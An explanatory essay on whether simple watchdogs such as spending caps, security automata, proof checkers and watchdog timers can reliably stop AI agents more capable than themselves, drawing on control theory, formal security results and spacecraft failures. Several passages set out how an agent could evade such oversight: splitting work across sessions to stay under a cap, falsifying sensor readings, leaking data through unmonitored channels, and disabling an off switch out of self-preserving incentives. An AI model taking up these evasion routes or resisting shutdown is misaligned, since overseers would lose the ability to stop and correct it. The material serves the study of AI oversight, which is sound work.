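# Can simple external watchdogs reliably halt agents more capable than themselves?

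## What a watchdog does and why capability might matter

A watchdog is a small device or program that sits outside an agent and stops it when a fixed condition holds. The agent can be anything that acts on its own, such as a refinery controller, a pilot, a trading program or an AI system. Most watchdogs are far simpler than the agents they stop. Whether a watchdog can reliably stop a much more capable agent has become a practical question, because companies now sell AI agents that work unattended and policymakers have proposed compulsory AI kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares these switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants.

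A spending cap is one of the simplest watchdogs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers set one when they start an agent. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the company's platform tracks the total cost of the agent's session, compares it with the cap before each new request to the model, and stops issuing requests once the total reaches the cap. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a cap of ten cents and a market-research brief to write. The agent made eleven tool calls, ten of them web searches, and the platform halted it at twelve cents. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent resumed where it had left off and finished at $1.83.

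At no point did the platform assess the brief, or whether the searches were sensible. It compared two numbers.

### Sensor, rule and switch

A watchdog has a sensor that measures something, a rule that decides whether the measurement calls for a stop, and a switch that carries out the stop. Process engineers divide their equipment the same way. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) splits a plant's safety system into input elements such as pressure transmitters, a logic solver, and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers. In the spending cap, the sensor is the running total, the rule is the comparison with the cap, and the switch is the gate that withholds the next request. The cap is a tripwire, meaning a fixed limit or forbidden event that triggers a stop.

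With these parts, the watchdog must detect the trouble, act on it, and make sure the agent stops completely and stays stopped.

A watchdog trips when it stops the agent. Failing to trip when it should is a miss, and tripping when nothing is wrong is a spurious trip. Avilla's ten-cent cap caused a spurious trip, as intended, because the agent was working properly and needed $1.83. The five-dollar cap let the job finish, but it would also have let an agent stuck in a useless loop waste five dollars. If a designer can adjust only one number, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Which error matters more depends on the application. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of lift doors, where designers accept many spurious trips to avoid closing the doors on a person, since passengers can almost always take the stairs. To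 reduce both errors at once, a designer needs a sensor or rule that better separates good behaviour from bad, and this is where the watchdog's understanding begins to matter.

To act, a watchdog must be working when it is needed. A watchdog is fail-safe if its own faults lead to a stop. Lundteigen describes a shutdown valve with a compressed spring that closes it when the power fails. This design causes more spurious trips, because every power cut interrupts production. A heartbeat applies the same idea to an agent or a link, which sends a regular signal to show that it is still working. If the signal is missing, the watchdog trips. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI on a heartbeat for data-centre chips, under which a chip would stop unless an authorising message arrived every minute.

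The watchdog also needs to be independent, which means it shares no component, credential or cause of failure that could disable it along with the agent's other safeguards. Lundteigen points out that if a plant ran its process shutdown, emergency shutdown and fire detection on one logic solver, a single fault could disable all three.

How the stop reaches the agent also matters. An in-band stop is a request sent to the agent, and it works only if the agent reads it and complies. An out-of-band stop acts on the agent's power, process, network or credentials whether or not the agent complies. Anthropic's cap is out-of-band because the platform withholds the requests the agent runs on.

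The two-cent overshoot by Avilla's agent is an example of run-on, which is what an agent still does after it should stop and before its effects cease. The platform lets a request already in progress finish, so the overshoot can reach one request for each thread of work. A complete stop also requires that every action with an outside effect pass through the watchdog. In computer security, this is called complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The spending cap mediates only what it can price: model use, web searches and running time. If a customer gave the agent a login to an online shop, the cap would not count purchases there.

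Whether a stop lasts depends partly on who can undo it. Anthropic's platform pauses the session and resumes it automatically once someone raises or removes the cap. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated packages, made the stop in its agent tool final. The tool doesn't prompt the user to continue, and the user has to edit the configuration to allow more spending. In either case, the agent must end up in a safe state, meaning one in which the system does no harm. An agent writing a brief can safely sit idle, but a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest airport.

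### What a more capable agent changes

An agent can be "more capable" in several ways, and each creates a different problem for a watchdog. An agent that acts faster does more damage between the stop signal and the actual halt. One that knows more may find harmful actions that the sensor does not measure, and one that plans further ahead may reach a bad result through steps that each stay within the watchdog's limit. An agent may also be able to predict when the watchdog will trip and choose its actions accordingly.

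How much an agent's capability matters depends largely on the kind of failure the watchdog faces. Sometimes the failure is accidental, as when a coding agent retries an unreliable test all night. The agent runs up a bill at the same rate however capable it is, and the spending cap stops it either way.

Sometimes the agent adapts to a known limit without touching the watchdog. Anthropic's cap applies to each session separately, so an agent that could split a job across ten sessions, each just under a $20 cap, might spend nearly $200 even though the sensor, rule and switch all worked perfectly. This can happen without any hostility to the cap, because any process that rewards finished work tends to favour behaviour that fits under the limit.

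The agent can also tamper with the watchdog itself by falsifying the sensor's readings, rewriting the rule or disconnecting the switch. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers while showing human operators false readings that looked normal. The worm drove motors far outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz, at one point to 1,410 hertz and then down to 2. People planned that attack, and the worry is that capable agents might work out such a plan for themselves.

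The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell draws a similar distinction in *The Off Switch*, the slides of a talk. He lists three "ordinary" engineering challenges. Stopping an agent may be expensive, it may be hard to judge whether the agent needs to be stopped, and the shutdown itself may be difficult. An agent that acts to prevent or subvert its shutdown is an "extraordinary" challenge.

### The safety engineers' answer

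Safety engineers hold that a switch can shut down a system without using any information about how that system works. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of systems in which a monitor watches a machine and a simple backup controller takes over from the main one before the machine reaches an unsafe state. They call this safety mechanism "entirely agnostic" to the structure of the main controller. Checking the mechanism therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they replace that controller.

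One of their examples, a car heading for a wall, shows why. Suppose the car is a distance *d* from the wall and moving at speed *v*, and full braking reduces its speed by one unit per unit of time. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so the watchdog must brake before *v*² exceeds 2*d*. A rule that waited for contact with the wall would trip too late, and the designer has to know the brakes well enough to calculate the margin. But the condition doesn't depend on the driver, so it is the same for a learner, a racing driver and a neural network.

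Engineers have long built on this idea in the Simplex architecture, whose motto Mohan and colleagues give as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Alongside its complex flight controller, the aircraft runs a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps it within the earlier design's limits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves a version safe without using any internal information about the advanced controller or its backup. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for guarding machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI agents.

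The guarantee has conditions beyond the proved limits on what any stopping device can enforce. Someone must be able to express the harm as a limit on things a sensor can measure, and the engineers' model of the machine must be close to the truth. Hobbs and colleagues state that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee. The watchdog must also stay out of the agent's reach. Mohan and colleagues designed their system to protect a plant even from an attacker with full administrative control of the main computer. This is possible because the safety controller and the switching logic run on a separate chip, which they assume only authorised staff can access.

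### Why a capable agent might prevent its own shutdown

The other standing answer, from people who study very capable AI, concerns that last assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more intelligent than people. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, developers run tests that the system may not know about, and a shutdown follows if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes pass a set limit. One of Bostrom's examples is a dummy internet port connected to the shutdown switch. Bostrom thought tripwires important while developers are still building a system, but very doubtful as a restraint on a full superintelligence, because people could hardly be sure that it would not find a way to subvert any tripwire they devised. He also observed that a working tripwire achieves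 nothing if the project's managers switch the system back on.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument as a small game to find out when it holds.

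In the game a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot's aim is to maximise value for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is

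Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain, Δ, is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action's value could be either positive or negative.

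The result can reverse if the robot has no uncertainty. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, then waiting is worth 9 on average and bypassing the switch is worth 10. In a version where the human first signals a preference, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

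The human in the game can judge the action, which a simple watchdog cannot do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a switch that goes off regardless of *U*, as a lightning strike might, and find that waiting is then never better than the best alternative. In the example above, a switch that tripped on a coin toss would make waiting worth 1, against 2 for bypassing it. Most real watchdogs fall between these two cases. One that stopped 80 per cent of the bad actions and 10 per cent of the good ones would make waiting worth 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, more than the 2 for bypassing it, so the robot would still do better to leave it in place. Misses and false trips affect the agent's reason to tolerate the watchdog as well as the watchdog's usefulness to its owner. This holds only for an agent that aims at the human's good, because an agent with some other goal only loses when a trip interrupts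 its work.

The game is deliberately simple. It involves a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Some researchers would rather build agents that accept being stopped than guard agents that may resist it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, with barriers that keep it from reaching that goal until people remove them once it has completed its tasks.

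The game also assumes that the robot can disable the switch, which safety engineers try to make impossible. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom's book gave too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, at the power station if necessary. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a cutoff at a single site is probably "technically trivial" ("you literally unplug a cable"), but that a global one would be almost impossible.

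## Which rules can be enforced by stopping alone

Even a watchdog that the agent cannot touch or bypass can enforce only some rules, because all it can do is stop the agent. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider identified the limits of all mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are examples. These mechanisms use the record of the run so far and have no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider excluded compilers because they get some of this information by analysing the program's text.

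### What a rule needs

A run is the sequence of actions an agent takes, which may be finite or infinite. The watchdog observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other runs the agent could have produced. Let *P* be the set of runs that the rule permits.

Stopping also works only if a run that breaks the rule can't be put right by anything the agent does later. Suppose a bookkeeping agent moves money between accounts, and every withdrawal must have a matching deposit. Between the withdrawal and the deposit, the books don't balance. If the watchdog allows the withdrawal, the agent may crash before making the deposit and leave the rule broken. If the watchdog stops the agent at the withdrawal, it prevents every correct transfer too.

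Finally, the watchdog has to trip at some particular step, so every forbidden run must break the rule after finitely many steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. Write σ for a run, σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps and τ for any continuation. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*.

Schneider proved that a watchdog that can only observe and stop an agent can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it contains a definite point after which nothing the agent does can make the run acceptable again. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that the agent must never print the letter Q is also a safety property.

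The spending cap fits the definition. If an agent with a five-dollar cap overspends, there is a first request that takes the total past five dollars, and no later action brings the total down.

A designer can use two consequences of the result. Several watchdogs running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so a complicated policy can be built from many simple ones. A watchdog that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original, because the original allows every run that the stricter rule allows. The stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, as Schneider notes, and in the extreme case it forbids every run.

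### A two-state watchdog for an e-mail agent

Schneider illustrates the idea with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A similar rule might forbid an e-mail agent from sending messages outside the company once it has opened a confidential file. The watchdog needs two states, Clean and Exposed, and starts in Clean.

| State | Agent opens a confidential file | Agent sends an outside message | Agent does anything else |
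|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, and move to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

Suppose the agent answers a customer, opens the salary list and e-mails a colleague about it. The watchdog allows all three actions and is now in the Exposed state. When the agent next tries to write to the customer, the table has no permitted move, so the watchdog stops the agent before the message is sent. Schneider calls this kind of watchdog a security automaton. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of possible inputs and a function that gives the next state for each input. If the function gives no next state, the watchdog stops the agent.

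This automaton stores a single bit and is the same for any agent, like the braking rule for the car heading for a wall. Fixed-rule checkers for AI agents rely on the same idea.

The column headings are hard to get right. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". An e-mail agent might paste the salaries into a calendar invitation, or request a web page whose address contains the figures. If the designer did not class these actions as outside messages, the watchdog treats them as "anything else" and allows them. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a route. The designer needs to know every way to send information out of the system at least as well as the agent does, but doesn't need to understand how the agent thinks.

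The agent must also be unable to overwrite the stored bit, because it could otherwise defeat the rule by changing Exposed back to Clean, without sending a forbidden message. To save time, a designer may forward to the automaton only the actions that could change its state or cause a trip. The agent must then also be unable to tamper with the filter that selects those actions.

### Rules with no moment of violation

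"The task is eventually done" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. It is not a safety property, because there is no step at which a watchdog could detect a violation. However long the agent has taken, it might still finish. Stopping it before then only guarantees that the task stays undone.

In Schneider's commercial example, a watchdog can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except provide the service, but it cannot ensure that the seller provides it, because the seller may halt and keep the money. When staying safe requires action, such as supplying a reactor with cooling water, the designer therefore has to add a second system that does this after the shutdown.

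The rule "nothing secret can be inferred from the output" fails for a different reason. Suppose an agent has read a confidential takeover plan and signs the company newsletter "Best wishes". If it always signs that way, readers learn nothing. If it would have written "Kind regards" had the takeover fallen through, anyone who knows the code can infer from the same sign-off that the takeover is going ahead. The agent's run is identical in both cases. Whether it breaks the rule depends on the whole set of runs the agent could produce, so no watchdog that judges runs one at a time can enforce the rule exactly, however sophisticated its test.

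In practice, designers replace it with a stricter rule. The e-mail automaton, for example, blocks every outside message after the agent opens a confidential file, including the great majority that would have revealed nothing. Even a stricter rule needs care, because removing runs can create a leak where there was none. If a watchdog held back the newsletter only when the takeover was going ahead, readers could learn of the takeover when no newsletter arrived.

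### Watchdogs with less memory

Schneider's automata may store as much of the past as they need, but small devices store less. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) measures how this limits the rules a watchdog can enforce. It studies watchdogs that record which events have occurred but not their order.

A watchdog that records which events have occurred, but not their order, is weaker than one that also records the order. The proof uses four events, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a rule that permits only the runs *abcd* and *badc*, along with their beginnings. After *a* and *b*, in either order, the weaker watchdog's record is the set {*a*, *b*}. To permit both runs, it must allow either *c* or *d* next. It therefore also allows *abdc* and *bacd*, which the rule forbids.

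The same thing can happen with an agent that may run a virus scan at any time but may install a program only if it has run a scan since downloading it. A watchdog that doesn't record the order of actions keeps the same record for "download, scan" and "scan, download", so it must either allow an unscanned installation or block a proper one.

Many useful rules can still be enforced despite the loss. The e-mail rule can, since it depends only on whether the agent has ever opened a confidential file. Fong shows that the same holds for the Chinese Wall policy, which keeps a consultant who has seen one company's data away from its competitors' data. Another rule classifies programs by what they do. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser, and the watchdog then refuses it access to the user's files.

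The kind of information a watchdog records can matter as much as the amount. Fong also examined stack inspection, a method used in Java that bases its decisions on the functions still in progress and discards the record of each one when it finishes. This type of method cannot enforce "no *b* once *a* has occurred". A watchdog that tracked only which files are open would let our e-mail agent open the salary list, close it and then write to the customer.

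Watchdogs with no memory, which judge each action in isolation, are at the bottom of Fong's ordering. They could ban all outside messages or all use of confidential files, but they could not allow each and forbid the two in sequence. The remedy can be simple. Fong points out that if every event carries its position in the sequence, a watchdog that stores only the set of events can enforce everything that one with a full history can.

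### Events that a watchdog can observe but not prevent

Some safety properties are unenforceable even with unlimited memory. Schneider had already noted an exception involving time, since a watchdog that halts a program cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) built this into the theory by dividing events into those the watchdog can prevent and those it can only observe.

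One rule forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. Another requires a delivery within three units of time after every request. Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense, because any violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. A watchdog can enforce the login rule by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking any login that comes too soon. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because the fourth clock tick without a delivery breaks that rule, and the watchdog can detect the missed deadline but can't stop the clock or make the delivery happen.

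Basin and colleagues prove that a watchdog can enforce a rule by stopping alone exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must be traceable to an event the watchdog can prevent. A program must be able to decide, for any finite run, whether some permitted run begins that way. And the rule must permit doing nothing at all. For rules written as automata with finitely many states, a program can check these conditions before anyone builds the watchdog, although the work may grow very quickly with the size of the automaton. If the automata also have an unlimited memory stack, no program can check the conditions in every case.

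Engineers work around this problem by setting an earlier limit, at a point where the watchdog can still act, as the car's braking rule does. This again replaces the real rule with a stricter one.

Such a limit is harder to find for an agent that deals with people. Once an agent has sent an e-mail persuading an employee to wire money abroad, its watchdog can at best observe the transfer. The last step it could have prevented was the e-mail, and picking out that e-mail from a thousand ordinary ones takes some understanding of what it will lead to. A simple watchdog could instead block every e-mail about payments, or require the bank to hold every transfer for a day so that it can still be stopped.

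### Changing actions instead of stopping the agent

A watchdog that holds a transfer does more than stop the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that watchdogs able to suppress an agent's actions and insert others can enforce strictly more rules than watchdogs that can only halt the agent.

To enforce a rule, a watchdog must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the actions of an agent that obeys the rule. A failure of soundness is a miss, and every spurious trip is a failure of transparency. A watchdog that can only halt can enforce exactly those safety properties that permit the empty run and for which a program can tell whether a given finite run complies.

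A watchdog that can suppress actions can enforce the bookkeeping rule. It intercepts the withdrawal, reports to the agent that it went through, and holds it until the matching deposit arrives, then releases both. If the agent crashes before the deposit, no money moves. Databases use the same method to keep half-finished transactions from taking effect.

Ligatti and colleagues call the general class renewal properties. A never-ending run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. The watchdog can therefore hold actions back until the run next reaches an acceptable point, release them and start again. Every safety property belongs to this class, and so do some liveness properties, such as "an agent that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The watchdog enforces the audit rule by holding back every action until the agent performs the audit. It can't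 make the agent perform one, but an agent that never does has no effect on the world, which must be acceptable under the rule.

A watchdog still cannot enforce some rules, such as "the agent eventually closes every file it opens." An agent could obey this rule forever while always opening the next file before closing the last, so that its files are never all closed at once. A watchdog that held back the agent's actions until all the files were closed would never release them.

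The more serious restriction for AI agents is that the watchdog must be able to hold back an action while the agent continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an e-mail whose reply the agent needs before it can go on. The watchdog can't get the reply without sending the e-mail. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on its timing, or insert one that requires a secret key it lacks. Holding back actions suits an agent that edits files or prepares a batch of payments. It works much less well for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because each step depends on a real response to the one before.

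### The claim that no program can decide what is harmful

The rules so far could be written down as lists of events. The rule people most want for a very capable AI is that it should do no harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program can enforce this rule.

Their argument starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* eventually stops when run on *I*. Now suppose there were a perfect harm checker, a program Harm(*R*, *D*) that always answers correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. Take any *T* and *I*, and write a new program that does the following:

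1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Then carry out an operation that harms people.

Running *T* is harmless, since it only computes. The new program therefore does harm if and only if *T* halts. Given this program, the harm checker would reveal whether *T* halts, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that containing it is impossible too.

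The proof is correct, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It is a case of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the general proof, which uses the same trick of constructing a program that runs the unknown program first and then behaves like one that has the property. The constructed program can be a few lines long, so if the theorem ruled out watchdogs for superintelligent machines, it would also rule them out for programmable pocket calculators.

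The proof does not rule out watchdogs, because it concerns a harm checker that has to predict what a program will do. A watchdog that stays in place while the program above runs can let *T* run, for ever if necessary, and trip when the harmful operation is about to begin, without determining whether *T* halts. This requires a sensor that can detect the harmful operation, which is explicit in the proof. A persuasive e-mail contains no such explicit operation, so the watchdog's designer has to predict harm or choose a stricter rule.

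Prediction is also possible if the owner accepts spurious trips. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. By the theorem, no checker can do both for every program, but a checker that does only the first is easy to build. It could analyse each program for an hour, using methods that never wrongly clear a harmful one, and block whatever it had not cleared by then. It would never miss a harmful program, but it would block infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, somebody could list them as exceptions and obtain a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out.

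Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, whose error rate can be as small as one likes but never zero. They do not separate unnecessary stops from missed violations. This distinction is crucial for a watchdog because its owner can choose to make every error an unnecessary stop, and then ask how much useful work the agent can still do.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a related objection. It points out that Rice's theorem concerns a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is clearly harmless. Similarly, no general procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A designer can also write a program that is easy to check, and could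 build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would take in the state of the world, so it could not be restricted in this way. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it is no longer an argument for impossibility. CSER concedes that complex programs may have consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice.

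In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and agree that no method can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment after it is built. They propose that developers assemble models from operations already proven to be aligned, so that every model built that way would be aligned too. They would also require each model to reach a final state within a finite number of steps. Under this proposal, developers rather than inspectors would have to establish alignment, and it remains open whether anyone can prove alignment for operations that are useful enough.

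### Making the agent supply the proof

A checker that blocks every program it cannot clear will block more safe programs as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent's programs grow more complex and a simple checker can clear fewer of them on its own. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) addresses this problem by requiring whoever writes a program to prove that it is safe, so that the checker only has to check the proof.

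The host, the computer that will run the program, first publishes a safety policy listing the operations it allows and the conditions for each. The programmer then writes the program and a formal proof that the program follows the policy, and sends both to the host. The host verifies the proof with a short, fast checker. If the proof is valid, the host can run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

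To ensure that the proof is about the program it received, the host computes a logical formula from that program's machine code. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. For each instruction that reads from memory, for example, the formula includes the claim that the program may read that address. For each loop, the program's author supplies a statement that should be true on every pass, and the formula requires that the statement be true at the start and that each pass keep it true. The host accepts the program only if the proof establishes exactly this formula.

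Necula's worked example is a hand-optimised machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If the check still succeeds, the code is safe, because it has a valid proof.

As long as the policy is sound and the checker has no bugs, a brilliant author has no better chance than a poor one of getting unsafe code through, because no valid proof of its safety exists. A more capable author even helps the host, because it can prove the safety of more complicated programs, so the checker rejects fewer useful ones. Since a proof covers every run of a program, it can in principle also establish properties that stopping could never enforce, such as that the program will finish.

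The host still has to trust the checker and the policy, and a capable author would look for weaknesses in both. The policy also guarantees only what it states. In Necula's example it requires the result to be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would pass. The host could easily add the missing requirement for a sum, but nobody knows how to write "harms no one" as a formula about machine code. An agent could therefore prove that its program touches only certain files and spends at most five dollars without proving anything about what people will do after reading the agent's e-mails.

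## Watchdog timers and heartbeat signals

A watchdog timer requires only a regular signal that the agent's software is still running, not a proof that the agent is safe, and it forces a restart if the signal stops. Many of the small processors in cars, spacecraft and kitchen appliances have one built in.

### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer counts down from a fixed value, say 100 milliseconds. The software runs in a loop and sends the timer a signal once per loop, which starts the countdown again. If the software crashes or gets stuck, the signals stop, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer restarts the processor.

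The software's signal is called a heartbeat, and the designer has to decide how long a gap to allow between heartbeats. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) advises taking the longest task that must run uninterrupted and adding a margin. If that task takes 80 milliseconds, a limit of 100 milliseconds leaves a margin of 20. A shorter limit might restart healthy software, and a longer one would leave a stuck machine uncontrolled for longer. The timer cannot prevent a missed deadline, but it limits how long the failure lasts by acting straight afterwards.

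Ganssle (2011) explains in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* that a crashed processor sometimes halts, but more often jumps to a random place in the program and keeps executing instructions from there. If those instructions include the one that restarts the watchdog's countdown, a basic timer may never trip.

A window watchdog makes this less likely by also tripping when the signal comes too early. One chip that Ganssle describes can be set to accept the signal only in the last quarter of the countdown, which for a 100-millisecond limit means between 75 and 100 milliseconds. A program stuck in a short loop might send the signal thousands of times a second, which would trip a window watchdog almost at once but would never trip a basic timer.

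A question-and-answer watchdog also checks what the software computes. It sends the processor a number, and the processor must perform a set calculation on it and return the result within the time window. In one version that In Compliance Magazine describes, the software must return four correct answers in order, which shows that it is running the right code in the right sequence. If each answer is an eight-bit number, a crashed program returning random numbers would get all four right about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts.

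These refinements are useless if the software can switch the watchdog off. Ganssle tells designers to assume that "runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity", and many built-in timers do not meet that standard. One Texas Instruments chip locks the timer's settings, but the software can easily unlock them. A Motorola chip lets the software write the settings only once, but it can still change the address where the processor resumes after a restart. Built-in timers also tend to share the processor's clock, so if the clock stops, the countdown stops too. Ganssle recommends a separate chip with its own clock, at a cost of about fifty cents.

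A watchdog must also prevent a malfunctioning program from undoing the stop. Ganssle was present when a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays failed. Faulty hardware crashed the software, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. The company's engineering vice-president then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed program was still executing instructions, and its signals led the watchdog to open the shutter again.

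### Clementine, NEAR and Pathfinder

In 1994 the American spacecraft Clementine mapped the Moon for two months and then left orbit to visit an asteroid. On 7 May its computer froze while a thruster was firing. The designers had foreseen this danger and set a time limit on firings, but the limit was software on the same computer, so it froze too.

Controllers on Earth spent 20 minutes sending software resets, an in-band stop, but Clementine's frozen computer did not respond to any of them. A hardware reset, an out-of-band stop, finally brought the spacecraft back. By then it had almost no fuel and was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute, and the controllers had to abandon the planned visit to the asteroid.

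The processor had a built-in watchdog timer. According to Ganssle, the team left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer, even though controllers had to send about 16 hardware resets earlier in the mission. The schedule was part of the trouble. *Mission Implementation*, a chapter of the National Academies' review of the project, says the spacecraft launched less than two years after approval, before the team had written and tested all its software. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) describes an unnamed mission, possibly Clementine, whose team planned an independent watchdog timer but never built it because resources were short. That mission's thrusters also kept firing until the mission was lost.

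Clementine's software team later wished it had used the timer, but doubted a simple one would have caught this failure. The later Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous mission (NEAR) provides better evidence. Its engineers learned from Clementine and put the time limit on thruster firings into hardware. According to the Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures in American military space projects, NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way and its thrusters fired thousands of times. The hard-wired timer cut off each firing instantly, and the spacecraft survived.

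Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997, began restarting itself a few days into its mission. Reeves (1997), who led Pathfinder's software team, explains the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* Eight times a second, one task distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments, and another prepared the next round of collection. Each checked that the other had finished.

The data task sometimes needed a lock held by a low-priority weather task. If medium-priority tasks then interrupted the weather task, it could not release the lock, and the data task missed its deadline. The scheduling task detected that the data task had not finished and restarted the computer.

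The restart preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's work until the next day. It did not fix the cause, so the fault could return whenever the spacecraft gathered weather data under a heavy load. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours, then changed the software so that a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of a more urgent task waiting for that lock. Reeves recalls in *Priority Inversion* that the team had seen the problem before landing but had given it low priority, partly because they knew the spacecraft would restart safely.

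Ganssle credits a reliable watchdog with saving Pathfinder. But according to Reeves, the check that tripped was software running on the spacecraft's only computer. It worked because one task was stuck while the others kept running. If the whole computer had frozen, as Clementine's did, the check would have frozen too.

### The dispute over Toyota's engine software

Sometimes one task dies while the rest of the software, including the part that sends the heartbeat, keeps running. This kind of failure was central to a lawsuit against Toyota. The plaintiffs included Jean Bookout and the representatives of Barbara Schwarz's estate (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry when it sped out of control in 2007, and Schwarz, a passenger, died in the crash.

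Software set the throttle in these cars. Koopman's (2014) slides on the case show a main processor and a separate monitor chip, each with its own software. The driver could not be sure of overpowering a stuck throttle, because pumping the brakes uses up the vacuum that assists them. According to Koopman, holding the car against a wide-open throttle then takes about 175 pounds of force on average.

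Michael Barr, a software expert who examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the watchdog could not detect when most of the processor's tasks had stopped running. A routine driven by a hardware timer sent the heartbeat, and that routine could keep running after other tasks had stopped. Barr argued that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open while the watchdog kept receiving the heartbeat.

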